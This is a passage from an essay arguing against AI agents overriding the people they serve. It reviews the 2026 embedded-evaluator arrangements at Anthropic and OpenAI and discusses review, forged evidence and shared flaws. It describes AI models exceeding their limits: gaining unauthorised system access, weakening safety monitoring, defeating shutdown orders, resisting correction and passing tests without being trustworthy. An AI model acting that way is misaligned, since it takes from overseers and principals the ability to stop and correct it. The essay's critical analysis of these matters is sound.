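In October 2026 Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of its safety information is too sensitive to publish, so it wants outsiders to examine it and report their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with much the same access as its own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

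METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, omits most of the evidence METR found most informative because Anthropic redacted it. METR was allowed to disclose this and to publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

METR had worked under tighter limits before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it made no redactions. They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, a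 reason that gets weaker as models improve.

OpenAI announced a similar programme in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo's work is the most relevant to override. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. The team will examine whether training encourages such subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. An AI that defeats a shutdown order is subverting a control, so the team might well discover a model with that tendency.

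OpenAI keeps a good deal of control over the assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week project on OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and disputes go to OpenAI's executives and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the committee will receive the full findings. According to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

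Critics think this falls short of what OpenAI CEO Sam Altman promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

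Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic could not take away, and notes that some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic compares the METR team with examiners who work inside banks, but a bank examiner's regulator can order the bank to stop what it is doing, whereas METR can only publish. Gyges goes too far, though, in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight, since a company with that aim would hardly let METR tell the public how much the company had redacted.

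None of these arrangements lets an outsider stop or reverse an override, so none of them amounts to external review.

### Challenging a single override in time

The assessors examine companies and models, while the woman whose agent has ignored her needs someone to examine what it has just done. Both kinds of scrutiny are useful. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its models, for example on whether it monitors the models everywhere it uses them. If it doesn't, nobody may learn of an override that a court could otherwise consider.

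But a good report on a model would not show how the woman's own agent behaves, because another company may have built the agent by connecting the model to other software. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, warned in October that tests of the model alone may miss the effect of that software, EconoTimes reports. For example, the model might accept shutdown in every test, but the agent's other software might restart the agent whenever a task is unfinished.

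Time is the greater difficulty. Apollo's investigation will last four months, and the woman has a few hours. Discovering that something went wrong can take even longer than the investigation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. One incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had overlooked some of the tests with internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. No hospital could search its past decisions so thoroughly, but the answer would still have come months too late for the woman's house.

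Quick decisions about individuals are possible. English judges, for example, hear urgent medical cases by telephone at night. Even with 100,000 overrides a year, spending half an hour on each would take 50,000 hours, which is the work of only about thirty full-time staff. Thorough investigations would take far longer, but half an hour is often enough to phone someone and find out whether they understand what they have asked for.

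Giving the reviewer a record that the agent did not write is harder. That record would have to come from separate software that the agent could not influence, and such software can have security flaws. In 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

If the agent keeps negotiating while the reviewer decides, it gets its way for the evening even if the reviewer later rules against it, and by morning it may have signed an agreement. It would be better for the agent to shut down as ordered and for a separate system to alert the reviewer that the talks end tonight. The reviewer could then ring the woman or her brother, and either of them could ring the bank.

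### Faulty values, false evidence and shared mistakes

Doctors and guardians can have bad values too. Rebecca Fierle thought she knew what kind of life was worth prolonging for her wards. But other people could recognise what was wrong with her decisions, because they shared enough of her background to understand them and could question her under oath. An AI gets its values from training, which can produce values its developer did not intend. Suppose training rewarded the bank agent for closing deals, and it came to want deals for their own sake. It would tend to conclude that shutdown orders mid-negotiation were bad for its principal, and it might believe this sincerely. If asked to check its values, it would judge them by those same faulty values.

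Agents can go wrong in this way without sinister goals. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

Tests give only limited evidence that an AI can be trusted. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that models may realise more often than the company believes that they are being tested, and that faults which appear only in particular situations may be harder to find, and more harmful, than expected. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on a company's alignment tests, outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has made it safer or only better at the tests. Courts have no equivalent of a licensing exam that could distinguish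 a trustworthy agent from one that had learned to pass.

Even an agent with good values can act on false evidence. A doctor who suspects delirium can take the patient's temperature and watch their eyes. The bank agent mostly sees text, which other people can write. If a relative who wants the house sold sends it a forged doctor's letter saying that the woman has dementia, the agent might ignore her in an attempt to protect her.

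A rule that allowed an agent to override its principal because of a doctor's letter would make forged letters more common, since people would have a reason to forge them. Suppose that 2 per cent of principals lack capacity, and that the agent receives a letter about half of these but only 0.1 per cent of the others. When a letter arrives, there is then a 91 per cent chance that the principal lacks capacity (0.01/0.01098). If forgeries raise the share of capable principals with letters to 2 per cent, the chance falls to 34 per cent (0.01/0.0296). An agent that had learned to trust letters before this happened would be wrong about two out of three times it acted on one.

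An AI can receive false information by accident as well as through deliberate forgery. In all four incidents that Anthropic describes, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet, so the systems it entered were real. An agent could be just as wrong about whether its principal is ill or whether a shutdown order is only an exercise.

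All four incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, which illustrates the further danger that one mistake can affect every copy of an AI that encounters it. Suppose 1,000 doctors each assess one capable patient, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly finding the patient incapable. They will make about 50 errors. If a second doctor has to agree, the number drops to two or three. Now suppose 1,000 copies of one model each assess one capable patient, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the model has a flaw that makes every copy wrong. The average number of errors is still 50, but usually there are none and occasionally there are 1,000. A second opinion from another copy would not help, because that copy would have the same flaw.

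Doctors' mistakes are not fully independent, because doctors train together and share prejudices, as their old habit of treating a patient's refusal as a sign of incapacity shows. Copies of a model do not always make the same mistakes, since they receive different messages. Shared flaws also have an advantage, because a developer who finds one can correct every copy at once, while retraining 1,000 doctors takes years. But if the flaw is a tendency to resist being stopped, the copies may also resist the correction.

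### Which gaps people could close

A defender of AI override can reply that most of these problems come from conditions in 2026 and aren't inherent to AI. The history of medicine supports this reply, since HL had no independent assessor in 1997 but English law required one by 2009. People could create similar safeguards for AI.

An AI's lack of authority is the easiest difference to remove, provided that the power it receives is narrow. A legislature could allow an insulin pump to keep running for ten minutes after a garbled order while an ambulance is on its way. The law could specify the trigger, the time limit and who may stop the pump sooner, and engineers could test the pump as thoroughly as they tested the system on the F-16. People could also authorise an override in advance, with an independent person certifying that they understood it. But nobody could properly test an agent with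 a general licence to override anyone it considers incapable, because nobody could list the situations in which it might use that power.

Governments could greatly strengthen outside review by giving evaluators secure funding and a legal right of access. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A legal right would resolve Gyges's complaint that the company can withdraw its permission. Urgent individual cases would still need a separate service, with its own records and its own way to switch an agent off.

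Some of the problems with evidence have ordinary solutions. An agent could ring the clinic before believing a doctor's letter, or accept only letters with a digital signature it could verify. It could get a second opinion from another company's model or, better, from a person who speaks to the principal. Neither would be perfect, since models from different companies learn from much of the same text, but both would catch mistakes that another copy of the same model would repeat.

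Faulty values are much harder to deal with. Researchers at Goodfire and elsewhere study the internal workings of models, and may one day be able to read an AI's aims directly. Until someone can do this reliably, people need to be able to stop an agent whose values turn out to be wrong. An agent that overrides people takes that ability away when it disagrees with them. Its confidence is no substitute for their ability to stop it, because an agent with faulty values could be just as confident.

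Closing the other gaps would also change the kind of agent the defender is defending. An agent with a licence, a time limit and an independent reviewer would no longer have the last word. It would still dominate its principal to some extent if she could not challenge the reviewer, but it would have to stop when the reviewer told it to. If the reviewer rang the woman and found her clear-headed and determined to end the talks, the agent would have to stop within minutes.
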